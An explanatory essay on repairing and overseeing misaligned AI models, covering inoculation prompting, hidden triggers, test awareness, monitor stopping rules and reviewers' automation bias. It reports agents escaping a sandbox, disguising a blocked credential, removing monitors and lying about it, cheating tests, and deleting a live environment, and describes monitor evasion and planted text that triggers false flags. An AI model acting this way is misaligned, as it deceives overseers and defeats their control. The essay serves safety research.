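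*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more diverse, and *inoculation prompting*. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that says cheating is acceptable in this case, and remove it afterwards. A model that cheats with permission should have less reason to become one that cheats against people's wishes. Inoculation prompting reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, but the model still learns to cheat on the tasks themselves. Anthropic has begun to use the method in training Claude.

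Outside researchers have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, repeated the experiment on open models in March 2026 and measured no benefit from inoculation. They agreed with a commenter that low misalignment rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much from this. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Over five training runs, the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in general, while inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

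Dubiński and colleagues tested whether misalignment remains after such remedies. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which is known to cause emergent misalignment, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers almost vanished on the standard questions. They were ten times as common, at 0.41%, when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the original coding tasks.

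That repair removed most of the misalignment. Before a repair of this kind, GPT-4o trained on the insecure code gives misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembles coding. But the remaining misalignment is hard to find. Even a tester who happened to ask for answers as Python strings would have about a 44% chance of seeing no misaligned answers in 200 questions.

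Much more misalignment survived when the researchers mixed the insecure code with harmless conversations from the start. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions but 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt. A few bad environments in a large training mixture are a similar case, so this result is relevant to the flawed environments that Anthropic reviewed. The trigger can also be a topic. After training on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous recipes for fish, a model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip.

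Inoculation can also leave triggers that bring the unwanted behavior back. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's persona in certain circumstances, and used an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters to suppress it. Without any system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With the inoculation prompt restored, they nearly always did, and some also did when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. These experiments used training examples written by another source, while Anthropic's model trained on its own attempts and reasoned before answering. Both differences seem to help. In a test with false trivia answers, the inoculation prompt brought out misalignment in 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers after training on another model's text, and in 11.6% after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figure was 18.4% in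 an experiment without reasoning and 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning. The researchers did not test full reinforcement learning, so the remaining risk in Anthropic's method is unknown.

They suggest that training changes a model's general tendencies and, separately, its tendencies in particular contexts, and that repairs mostly affect the general ones. If they are right, a developer should test a repaired model in the contexts where it learned the fault. This is easy when the developer knows which training data caused it. The broadband assistant's developer may not know, and would then have to try many formats, such as pasted emails, long conversations and tasks with tools.

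A repair can also pass its tests and then fail after later training. Jose and Stastny wrote about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their environments, and trained a model on them. They hoped the documents would protect the model during later training that had no inoculation of its own. The model appeared to accept the idea. It expressed this view when asked directly, applied it to related tasks, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a combined scale where higher is worse, its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents.

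The researchers think the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad conduct instead of breaking it. Even before the model learned to cheat, one test showed that the documents had made it more likely to misbehave in a scenario where it could prevent the installation of a monitoring system. Anyone who looked only at the tests of belief, which measured what the repair was designed to change, would have missed this warning.

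### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a better score may mean only that it recognises more tests. Let *a* be the share of test cases that it recognises. The measured failure rate is then

*measured rate* = *a* × *rate when it suspects a test* + (1 − *a*) × *rate when it doesn't*

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises half of the test cases as tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. If a repair only makes the model better at recognising tests, so that it now recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1%. In real use, where the model doesn't suspect a test, the rate stays at 10%.

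In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained reasoning models to consider written principles against covert action before acting. Covert actions became less common in tests, but the models also became more aware that they were being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so at least part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. In its 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found a similar combination of better behaviour and more frequent suspicion of being tested.

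Researchers measure test awareness in two ways, which the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls unprompted and prompted. The unprompted measure counts how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning or answers. For the prompted measure, researchers ask the model to tell tests from real use. The unprompted measure is easier to collect but misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained so they could study behaviour that depends on oversight. This model voiced awareness of a test in 0% to 1% of episodes, compared with 6% to 23% for the original model and a control. A model that rarely mentions tests may therefore still recognise them, so a low count is weak evidence that it can't.

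Chen and colleagues checked for test awareness when their agents repaired larger models. An AI judge scored each conversation from 1, for no sign of awareness, to 10, for a model that states unprompted that it is being tested and explains how it can tell. The researchers rejected any repair that measurably raised the score. This blocks one kind of false success, but a model that recognises tests without mentioning them would still pass the check. If a developer used the same score in training, the model might simply learn not to mention tests, just as Baker's model stopped mentioning that it was cheating.

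A developer can instead compare the repaired and original models on test cases taken from real use, which are harder to recognise as tests. This is easy for the broadband assistant because the company has a log of ordinary chats. For an agent with access to dangerous tools, it is difficult to build a realistic test without risking real harm.

### Wrong conclusions without sabotage

Individual tests can mislead, and combining many of them doesn't necessarily help. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next model is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not *scheming*, meaning that it doesn't covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security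 Institute, argue that such an assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The assessment depends on judgements that have no clear criterion and that people systematically get wrong. Examples are how much a test result implies about real use, and how far two results rest on the same assumption.
2. The research will therefore contain errors that reviewers don't notice.
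3. These errors will be harder to find in AI-generated research than in human research.
4. Developers can't count on experience to reveal the errors, because they may learn of a mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

There is good evidence that the judgements are difficult. Jose and Stastny's artificial documents passed a series of tests but still did not protect the model. There is less evidence that people get such judgements systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether" despite a lack of evidence. This shows that a whole field can be wrong, but not how often reviewers of alignment research will be. Anthropic's mistaken first diagnosis of its break-ins is a closer example, but its own researchers corrected it within six weeks.

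Reviewers may miss errors more often in AI-generated alignment research than in human research, but this is still a prediction, since nobody seems to have compared the two. Training on human approval may leave mainly the errors that people don't spot. Bowkis and colleagues point out that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, while GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. But they concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They also expect AI agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Once someone has noticed a mistake of that kind, a simple program can look for it. Future research may also rest on arguments that people can't follow. This hardly applies to current repairs, because Chen's agents had to describe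 each one in a readable paper, although few people would have time to read all 1,601 papers.

The concern that AI-generated research will be more uniform has better support. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods proposed by Chen's agents trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used the same general type of training. Some of this uniformity came from the set-up, because the agents read the same survey and could see each other's results. Human researchers also copy whatever works. Still, if the favoured method has a hidden flaw, nearly all the repairs will share it.

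If tests share a flaw, passing many of them can be much weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is misaligned, then runs ten tests. An aligned model would pass every test, and a misaligned one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of misalignment to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests assume that the model can't recognise a test, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false. If it is false, a misaligned model would pass everything. Ten passes then leave the chance of misalignment at about 9%, and more tests of the same kind would barely reduce it.

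Whether experience can correct errors depends on the failure. The broadband assistant makes its mistake often, the customer's record shows the mistake, and the company can refund the fee. If a repair fails, the company should find out within weeks. Anthropic's break-ins, by contrast, were rare, and Anthropic found them only by searching old transcripts. If a model can do irreversible harm or conceal what it does, the fourth step is hard to dispute.

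### Does a benchmark settle the matter?

Chen and colleagues reply that repairing measurable failures is safer than the research Bowkis describes. In their August version, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a repair works. (A benchmark is a standard test that different researchers can use.) In the later version, they refer more cautiously to benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance, which they contrast with open-ended human judgement.

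A test score doesn't depend on how persuasively an agent describes its repair, so an agent can't raise the score with a plausible but mistaken argument. Where the correct answer is a matter of record, such as the month a contract ends, a program can score the test with little room for error.

But people still have to choose the benchmark and decide what a good score implies. Before Chen's team accepted a test, someone read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses and judged whether the test measured the intended failure. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that tasks which look clear-cut contain many such decisions. Some of the tests also relied on AI judges, whose mistakes a repair can exploit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests only approximate misalignment in real use, and that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. So the two groups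 disagree less than they first seem to. A benchmark can show that the assistant now gives the right month on a given set of questions, but people still have to judge whether it has stopped deferring to mistaken customers in general.

In Chen's main experiment, that judgement depended heavily on one family of models. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the repairs and checked the code for rule-breaking, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted the audits and scored them. Both models come from the same developer and probably share much of their training, so they may miss the same problems. The tests with fixed scoring rules provide some independent evidence, but the audits provide less than their number suggests.

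### What a second test adds

Suppose that 30% of proposed repairs are real and the rest are superficial, meaning they improve the score without removing the misaligned disposition. A first test passes 95% of the real repairs and 40% of the superficial ones. The developer then runs a second test on the repairs that passed. If the second test is independent of the first, it passes 95% of the remaining real repairs and 20% of the remaining superficial ones. If it has the same blind spot, it passes 95% of the remaining real repairs and 90% of the remaining superficial ones. These figures are invented, and the table applies them to 1,000 proposed repairs.

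| Tests passed | Real repairs left | Superficial repairs left | Chance that a repair is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| First test | 285 | 280 | 50% |
| First test and an independent second test | 271 | 56 | 83% |
| First test and a second test with the same blind spot | 271 | 252 | 52% |

The approver sees two passes in both of the last two rows, but the second pass removes most of the doubt in one row and almost none in the other. The difference depends on how many superficial repairs the second test can catch after they have passed the first. The second test's accuracy over all repairs doesn't measure this, because easy cases may account for most of its success.

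A developer can estimate how often two tests miss the same superficial repairs by making some of these repairs on purpose. The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest a method, which is to train a fault into a model, hide it with further training on harmless examples, and confirm that the right prompt still brings it out. If 40 out of 100 such models pass the first test and 36 of those also pass the second, the second test catches only four of the models that the first missed, so it adds little as a further check. The estimate may not hold for real repairs, which may be superficial in ways that nobody has thought of.

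### Keeping some detectors out of the repair loop

A developer should therefore keep at least one detector out of the repair process, so that no agent trains against it, chooses repairs by its score or reads its flags. The developer should also use different models to propose repairs and to judge them. Petri audits were good evidence in Chen's main experiment, where they played no part in choosing repairs, but weaker evidence in the run where Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score.

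Keeping a detector separate means not training on its findings, which would often be the most useful material for the next repair. If the reserved detector catches the broadband assistant agreeing with customers who paste in an old email, the company will naturally want to add such emails to the training data, but it would then need another detector to check the result. These replacements take work to build and maintain, and for rare failures there may not be enough cases for more than one test.

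Even if the company learns only whether each repair passed or failed, repeated attempts make it more likely that a superficial repair will pass. Suppose 20% of superficial repairs would pass a reserved test. If the company submits ten of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The company should set a limit on attempts beforehand and tell the approver how many it has made.

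Using a different model as the judge is also difficult. A developer's most capable judge may be the model that proposed the repair, and using a competitor's model may require sending confidential logs outside the company. Models from different developers also learn from much of the same public text, so they can miss the same errors. For the broadband assistant, the best independent judge may be a short program that checks each date against the customer's record.

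## Which corrections may a system carry out without waiting for a person?

Checking a flag takes time, and a model that is misbehaving may keep doing harm in the meantime. A system that acts at once can prevent that harm, but it will sometimes stop a model that was doing nothing wrong. Whether it should wait depends on how likely the flag is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake could do before a person decides.

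### A rule for stopping

Suppose a monitor flags a session and a person needs *t* hours to look into it. Let *p* be the chance that the flag is right, *h* the harm a real failure does in each hour it continues, and *c* the cost per hour of a wrongful stop. The threshold given earlier for any correction, *C*/(*H* + *C*), applies here with *H* = *ht* and *C* = *ct*. Stopping at once is therefore better when

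*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

The length of the review doesn't affect whether the system should stop a session, because a slower review increases the harm from a missed failure and from a wrongful stop in the same proportion. If a real failure does 20 units of harm an hour and a wrongful stop does 1, the system should stop any session with more than about a 5% chance of a real failure. This is the right policy even though most of the sessions it stops may turn out to have had no failure.

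The rule assumes that a wrongful stop costs nothing more once the reviewer lifts it. This is roughly true of a paused session, but not of retraining, which can do damage that the reviewer doesn't notice. If *K* is the harm that remains after the review, acting at once is better only when

*p* > (*ct* + *K*) / (*ct* + *K* + *ht*)

With the same half-hour review and *K* of 100, the required probability rises from 5% to 91%. Even this overstates the case for automatic retraining, since the formula assumes that the correction takes effect immediately. Retraining usually takes hours, so skipping a half-hour review saves little.

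The hourly rule also fails when the harm comes all at once. An agent can delete a customer database in a second, so stopping it ten minutes later doesn't prevent the damage. The system has to check actions like this before they run, which also delays every harmless action.

### Why most flags may be false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if real failures are rare. Suppose a developer's models handle a million sessions a day, and 1 in 10,000 is misaligned. A monitor catches 90% of the misaligned sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. Stopping at once after a flag is then worthwhile only if an hour of real failure does at least 11 times as much harm as an hour of unnecessary stoppage.

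The result depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of sessions that are misaligned in the first place.

| Misaligned sessions | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Chance that a flag is right | Harm ratio (*h*/*c*) needed to stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | About 1,000 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% | 111 |

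A coding agent with access to company servers could easily exceed a ratio of 11, but a slightly too agreeable chat assistant probably wouldn't.

As models improve, each flag is less likely to be right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If real failures halve in the example while the false alarm rate stays the same, the chance that a flag is right falls from 8% to about 4%, and the required ratio doubles to 22. Even if the model were perfect, a monitor with a 0.1% false alarm rate would stop a thousand innocent sessions a day, so better alignment alone would not fulfil OpenAI's hope, stated in *Path to Astra* (2026), that future models will be so well aligned that they never trigger its monitors.

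A second check helps a great deal. Suppose it confirms 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false ones. That leaves 81 correct flags and 50 false ones, so a flag that passes both checks has a 62% chance of being right. The benefit is smaller if the two checks tend to make the same mistakes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the several stages of checks OpenAI uses in its own training and testing. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces, and they pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and more thorough. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

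The monitor's accuracy can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI found that Astra writes shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and leaves out more of the evidence a monitor needs. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. If the monitor in the example caught 45% of failures instead of 90%, it would miss more than half of them, and only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

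OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be recognizable even without the model's written reasoning. Subtle misconduct is harder to detect because deliberately poor research looks much like an honest mistake. Automatic stops therefore suit destructive actions best, since the flag is more likely to be right and waiting for a person does more harm.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let their systems do

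Both companies already use automatic stops. The designs differ in how much the software does alone and in who can start the work again.

| Where | What the software does | Who can restart the work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, the connection for other companies' software | Stops the conversation, if the type of connection allows it | Nobody can resume that conversation |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Pauses or ends the chat | The user, where OpenAI offers the option |
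| OpenAI's long-running internal model | Pauses the session and alerts the user | The user |
| OpenAI's training runs and evaluations | Pages staff, who have 30 minutes to rule out a real problem | OpenAI doesn't say |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person | Anthropic doesn't say |
| Anthropic's high-risk training environments | Runs a modified version of the same monitor | Staff, after a manual review, for some of the environments still on hold |

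The monitor in OpenAI's API looks for signs that an agent has misread its instructions, such as when moving sensitive data or making destructive changes. *Misalignment monitoring*, an OpenAI guide for software developers, says the monitor runs alongside the agent without holding up each action, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. Stopping the conversation doesn't undo a completed action. The guide also warns that an alert marked "paused" confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, not that the agent has stopped.

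This monitor's coverage depends on how the customer's software connects to OpenAI, a choice the customer may have made for other reasons. OpenAI can stop a conversation only if the connection lets it recognise the next request as part of that conversation. For some other requests it can only send an alert, and the monitor doesn't run at all on Chat Completions connections. After a stop, OpenAI tells customers not to retry automatically, to keep the records, and to have someone responsible for the task compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do.

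Nobody can resume the conversation, so a false alarm three hours into a task wastes more than the time it takes to review. In the stopping rule, *K* is no longer zero. ChatGPT users usually fare better. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says that they can read the monitor's findings and, where the option is available, let the agent continue. Some users can't let it continue, including people on mobile devices and customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to keep. They also don't get a detailed explanation, so they would have little basis for overruling the monitor.

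OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI staff told it to post the results of one test only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The test's instructions were to submit results to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment, found one and submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but stopping the model could not have taken the information back, because other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

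In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when needed. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a monitor that checked one action at a time would probably have missed the purpose. OpenAI withdrew its staff's access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole session. The monitor pauses the session when it detects a possible attempt to get around a restriction, and the user can continue if the alarm was false.

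OpenAI then replayed some of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to shut down every program it was allowed to stop on its machine, and damage was avoided only because the command happened to time out before it ran. OpenAI doesn't give a false alarm rate, but it says that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced needless interruptions.

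If a stopped system could harm people other than the user, someone other than the user should decide whether to restart it. The user is a good person to ask about what they wanted, but they also want the task finished and may not be the one harmed if the monitor was right. For example, an employee whose agent is probing a colleague's computer has less reason to stop it than the colleague does.

In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI had new tools for its training runs that would trigger "an automatic pause" if staff didn't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. According to OpenAI's own post, however, the system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that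 the flag is false. Unlike an automatic pause, this one might not happen if nobody responds to the page.

The default is still useful because staff have to justify continuing, not stopping. But the stopping rule suggests that for the most serious alerts, the pause should come before the 30 minutes rather than after. An hour of a real break-in is likely to do far more than 11 times the harm of an hour's idle training, even though idling thousands of processors is expensive. OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its system notices something, so up to an hour could pass before anyone pauses the run.

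Any such rule also depends on a working monitor. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the monitoring of their work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). One of them, told not to post in Slack while it gathered feedback there, eventually had a second agent empty the lists of people who received safety alerts. The other removed a monitor while copying code from one system to another, then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI didn't give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately, and nothing stopped either run automatically.

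OpenAI has since told its automated reviewer of agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to terminate any workload that lacks adequate monitoring. An automatic stop works well here because software can check whether a monitor is running without guessing what the model intends. A mistaken stop would delay the work by little more than the time it takes to reconnect the monitor.

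The monitor in Anthropic's tests blocks actions before they run, so it is the only one of these designs that clearly deals with harm that happens all at once. When outside organisations test its unreleased models for hacking ability, Anthropic asks them to monitor runs live too, and to give the monitor a statement of what is in scope. Without that statement, a monitor can't distinguish a permitted attack on a practice target from a real break-in.

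### How automatic corrections go wrong

The most common drawback is interrupted work, which affects long tasks most. If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm per check, a task with 10 independent checks has about a 1% chance of being wrongly stopped, and a task with 1,000 checks has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). OpenAI warns Astra's users that its safety checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

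A stop can also leave a task half done. Suppose the broadband company's assistant is moving a customer to a new contract, and the monitor stops it after it has cancelled the old one. The customer has no internet connection, and the company's records wrongly list her as having asked to leave. Database software avoids this by grouping steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent that works through several systems lacks this protection unless engineers build it, for instance by letting the monitor interrupt only between complete operations.

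#### Provoked false alarms

The base-rate calculation assumes that nobody is trying to set off the monitor. Someone who wants to disrupt the broadband company could paste text into the chat that makes the assistant look as if it has gone wrong. If the attacker adds 9,000 false flags a day to the earlier example, the chance that a flag is right falls from 8% to below 1%. The company then has to choose between stopping many harmless sessions and ignoring flags, which may be what the attacker wanted.

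Network security has a similar problem. An attacker can sometimes forge the sender's address, so a system that automatically blocks the apparent source of an attack can block someone who had no part in it.

An attacker gains more from triggering a stop when it affects more users. If a flag stops only the session in which it was raised, the attacker mostly interrupts his own chats. If 20 flags in an hour make the system withdraw the cancellation tool from everyone, he can disable the tool with 20 fake chats. A system could count only flags from different, verified customers, and a person could decide on any stop that affects users not involved in the flags. Even if each flag stops only its own session, an attacker would still be able to stop many sessions by hiding text that triggers flags in a web page that many agents read.

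#### Corrections that interact

Two automatic corrections that each make sense can still do harm together. Suppose one system responds to the broadband assistant's errors by instructing it to quote the date from the customer's record. A privacy filter then blocks those answers because they contain personal data. Customers ask again, the filter blocks more answers, and a third system classifies the rise as a sign of an attack and shuts the assistant down. Ten automatic corrections form 45 pairs that could interact, and few developers would test them all.

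Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a much larger failure of this kind in October 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the company blamed a bug in its automation software. In Amazon's account, two copies of a program that maintained network addresses were running at once. One was running late and applied an old set of addresses, which the other then deleted because it was out of date. This left a major database service with no working address. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers had to do it by hand.

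OpenAI's two agents also show how instructions can interact. A ban on Slack messages and a request to copy code faithfully are both reasonable, but each resulted in less monitoring. An agent that can edit a deployed system to correct it could remove a safeguard in the same way, without appearing to attack the system. A simple precaution is to let only one automatic correction take effect at a time, with a waiting period before the next.

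#### Fixes that cause outages

A smaller AWS outage, in December 2025, involved an AI agent, Amazon's coding tool Kiro. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused the outage. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper said Kiro had decided on its own to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* puts the interruption at 13 hours and notes that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it.

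Amazon disputed the story. It said the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second such incident at AWS entirely false.

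The two accounts are partly compatible. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment and been able to do so only because its permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same. But permissions that are safe for an experienced engineer, who would hesitate before deleting a live system, may not be safe for an agent that treats deletion as another way to start clean. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which puts a person back into the process whichever account is correct.

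Deleting and rebuilding a system has a large *K* in the stopping rule, even though it looks like a quick fix. A system that can act alone should therefore have permission to make only the corrections that someone has judged safe, not to do everything an engineer could.

### Changes approved in advance

A person can approve a kind of change in advance, along with the conditions under which the system may make it. This avoids both waiting for a person each time and letting the system decide. Regulators already use this approach for some software that changes after it goes on sale.

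In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves as it receives new data, this could mean a review for every update. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The FDA's guidance asks for three things:

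- a description of the planned changes, including whether software or people will put them into effect;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another.

The maker can release a change without another submission if the change stays within the plan and passes its tests. If the change fails its tests, the maker should record the failure and not release the change.

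A 2019 FDA discussion paper shows where the limit might lie, using a hypothetical example of software that warns hospital staff when an intensive-care patient is becoming unstable. Under an agreed plan, the maker could retrain the software to raise fewer false alarms while detecting at least as many real emergencies. The maker would need a further review before claiming that the software predicts emergencies 15 minutes ahead, because staff would then be using it for a purpose the FDA had not assessed.

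Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act follows similar reasoning. It applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and must pass another after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned for in that assessment. But for many high-risk systems the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the plan doesn't need an outside body's approval.

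The broadband assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, and neither rule was written with a general-purpose chat model in mind. The company could still adopt a plan of its own. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Changes the system may make at once | Pause a chat; withhold the cancellation tool |
| Changes it may make after testing | Restore an earlier approved prompt; add or delete lines from an approved list |
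| Trigger | In one day, ten verified customers receive a date that contradicts their record |
| Tests | On 2,000 held-out chats, the assistant confirms a wrong date in no more than 2% and contradicts no more than 2% of the customers who are right |
| Attempts | No more than three on the held-out chats before a person takes over |
| Release | 5% of chats for one day, then all of them |
| Automatic reversal | Return to the last approved version if errors or complaints exceed a set level |
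| Forbidden changes | The model's weights, the monitor, the tests, the system's own permissions and the plan itself |
| Notice and expiry | The system tells a named person about every change. The plan lapses after six months, or when the developer replaces the underlying model |

The trial release can catch common faults but may miss rare ones. If the company has 10,000 chats a day, a 5% trial covers 500 of them. A new fault that affects 1% of chats would almost certainly appear at least once, but one that affects 0.1% would have about a 61% chance of not appearing (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Someone or something also has to recognise the fault when it appears.

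A plan that allowed the system to retrain the model would be much harder to write. The warning software has one job, so its maker can count the emergencies it catches and the false alarms it raises. A language model does thousands of things, and the plan would have to specify which of them a repair may make worse, and by how much. Checking even a simple limit would take a large test. To measure a score of around 60% to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 9,200 questions. The developer would need that many for each ability it wanted to measure that precisely, and some abilities would still have no test.

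Filters are a better candidate for automatic retraining. Like the hospital software, a filter has a narrow job, and a developer can measure how much it blocks correctly and how much by mistake. A developer could let a system retrain a filter each week within fixed limits on both, as long as the filter didn't also monitor the system's own work.

The plan has to limit the total change as well as the change from each update. Suppose each update may lower the assistant's score for following instructions by up to 1 point, and the system makes one update a month. After a year, the score could be 12 points lower even though every update complied with the plan. The system should therefore compare each new version with the last one a person approved, not with the version it replaces.

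## Do human reviewers catch bad recommendations?

Leaving the riskier corrections to a person protects users only if that person notices when a recommendation is wrong. In experiments, even professionals working in their own field often miss bad recommendations. Reviewers seem to do better when they get few proposals and have the time and means to check them. Someone who approves model changes can work under those conditions, unlike someone who clears a thousand flags a day.

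### How often people follow wrong advice

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, screened 13,821 papers from aviation, medicine and other fields and kept 74. Goddard's doctoral thesis, which contains a longer version of the review, pools the four most similar medical studies. In three of them doctors interpreted heart traces, and in the fourth nurses looked for mistakes in drug orders. Participants who worked with faulty computer output made the wrong decision in 54% of cases (231 of 427), compared with 42% (172 of 407) for those without it. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that faulty output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% interval 11% to 44%).

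Many of the people who made a mistake after bad advice would therefore have made one anyway. A cleaner measure is how often someone changes a right answer to a wrong one. In four further studies, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

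| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers didn't test the radiologists without AI. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, so the drop overstates the harm compared with unaided reading. Still, a score of 20% is hard to explain unless many readers adopted the wrong rating.

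Bad advice may also change what people look at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the AI wrongly marked some cancer cases as clear. The median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71% to 39%, and readers spent less time looking at those cases. A reviewer who skims the evidence because of the advice is less likely to notice that the advice is wrong.

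Training doesn't seem to prevent people from following bad recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the errors were in three of the six cases, and that the first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 23 points on each case that contained them. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

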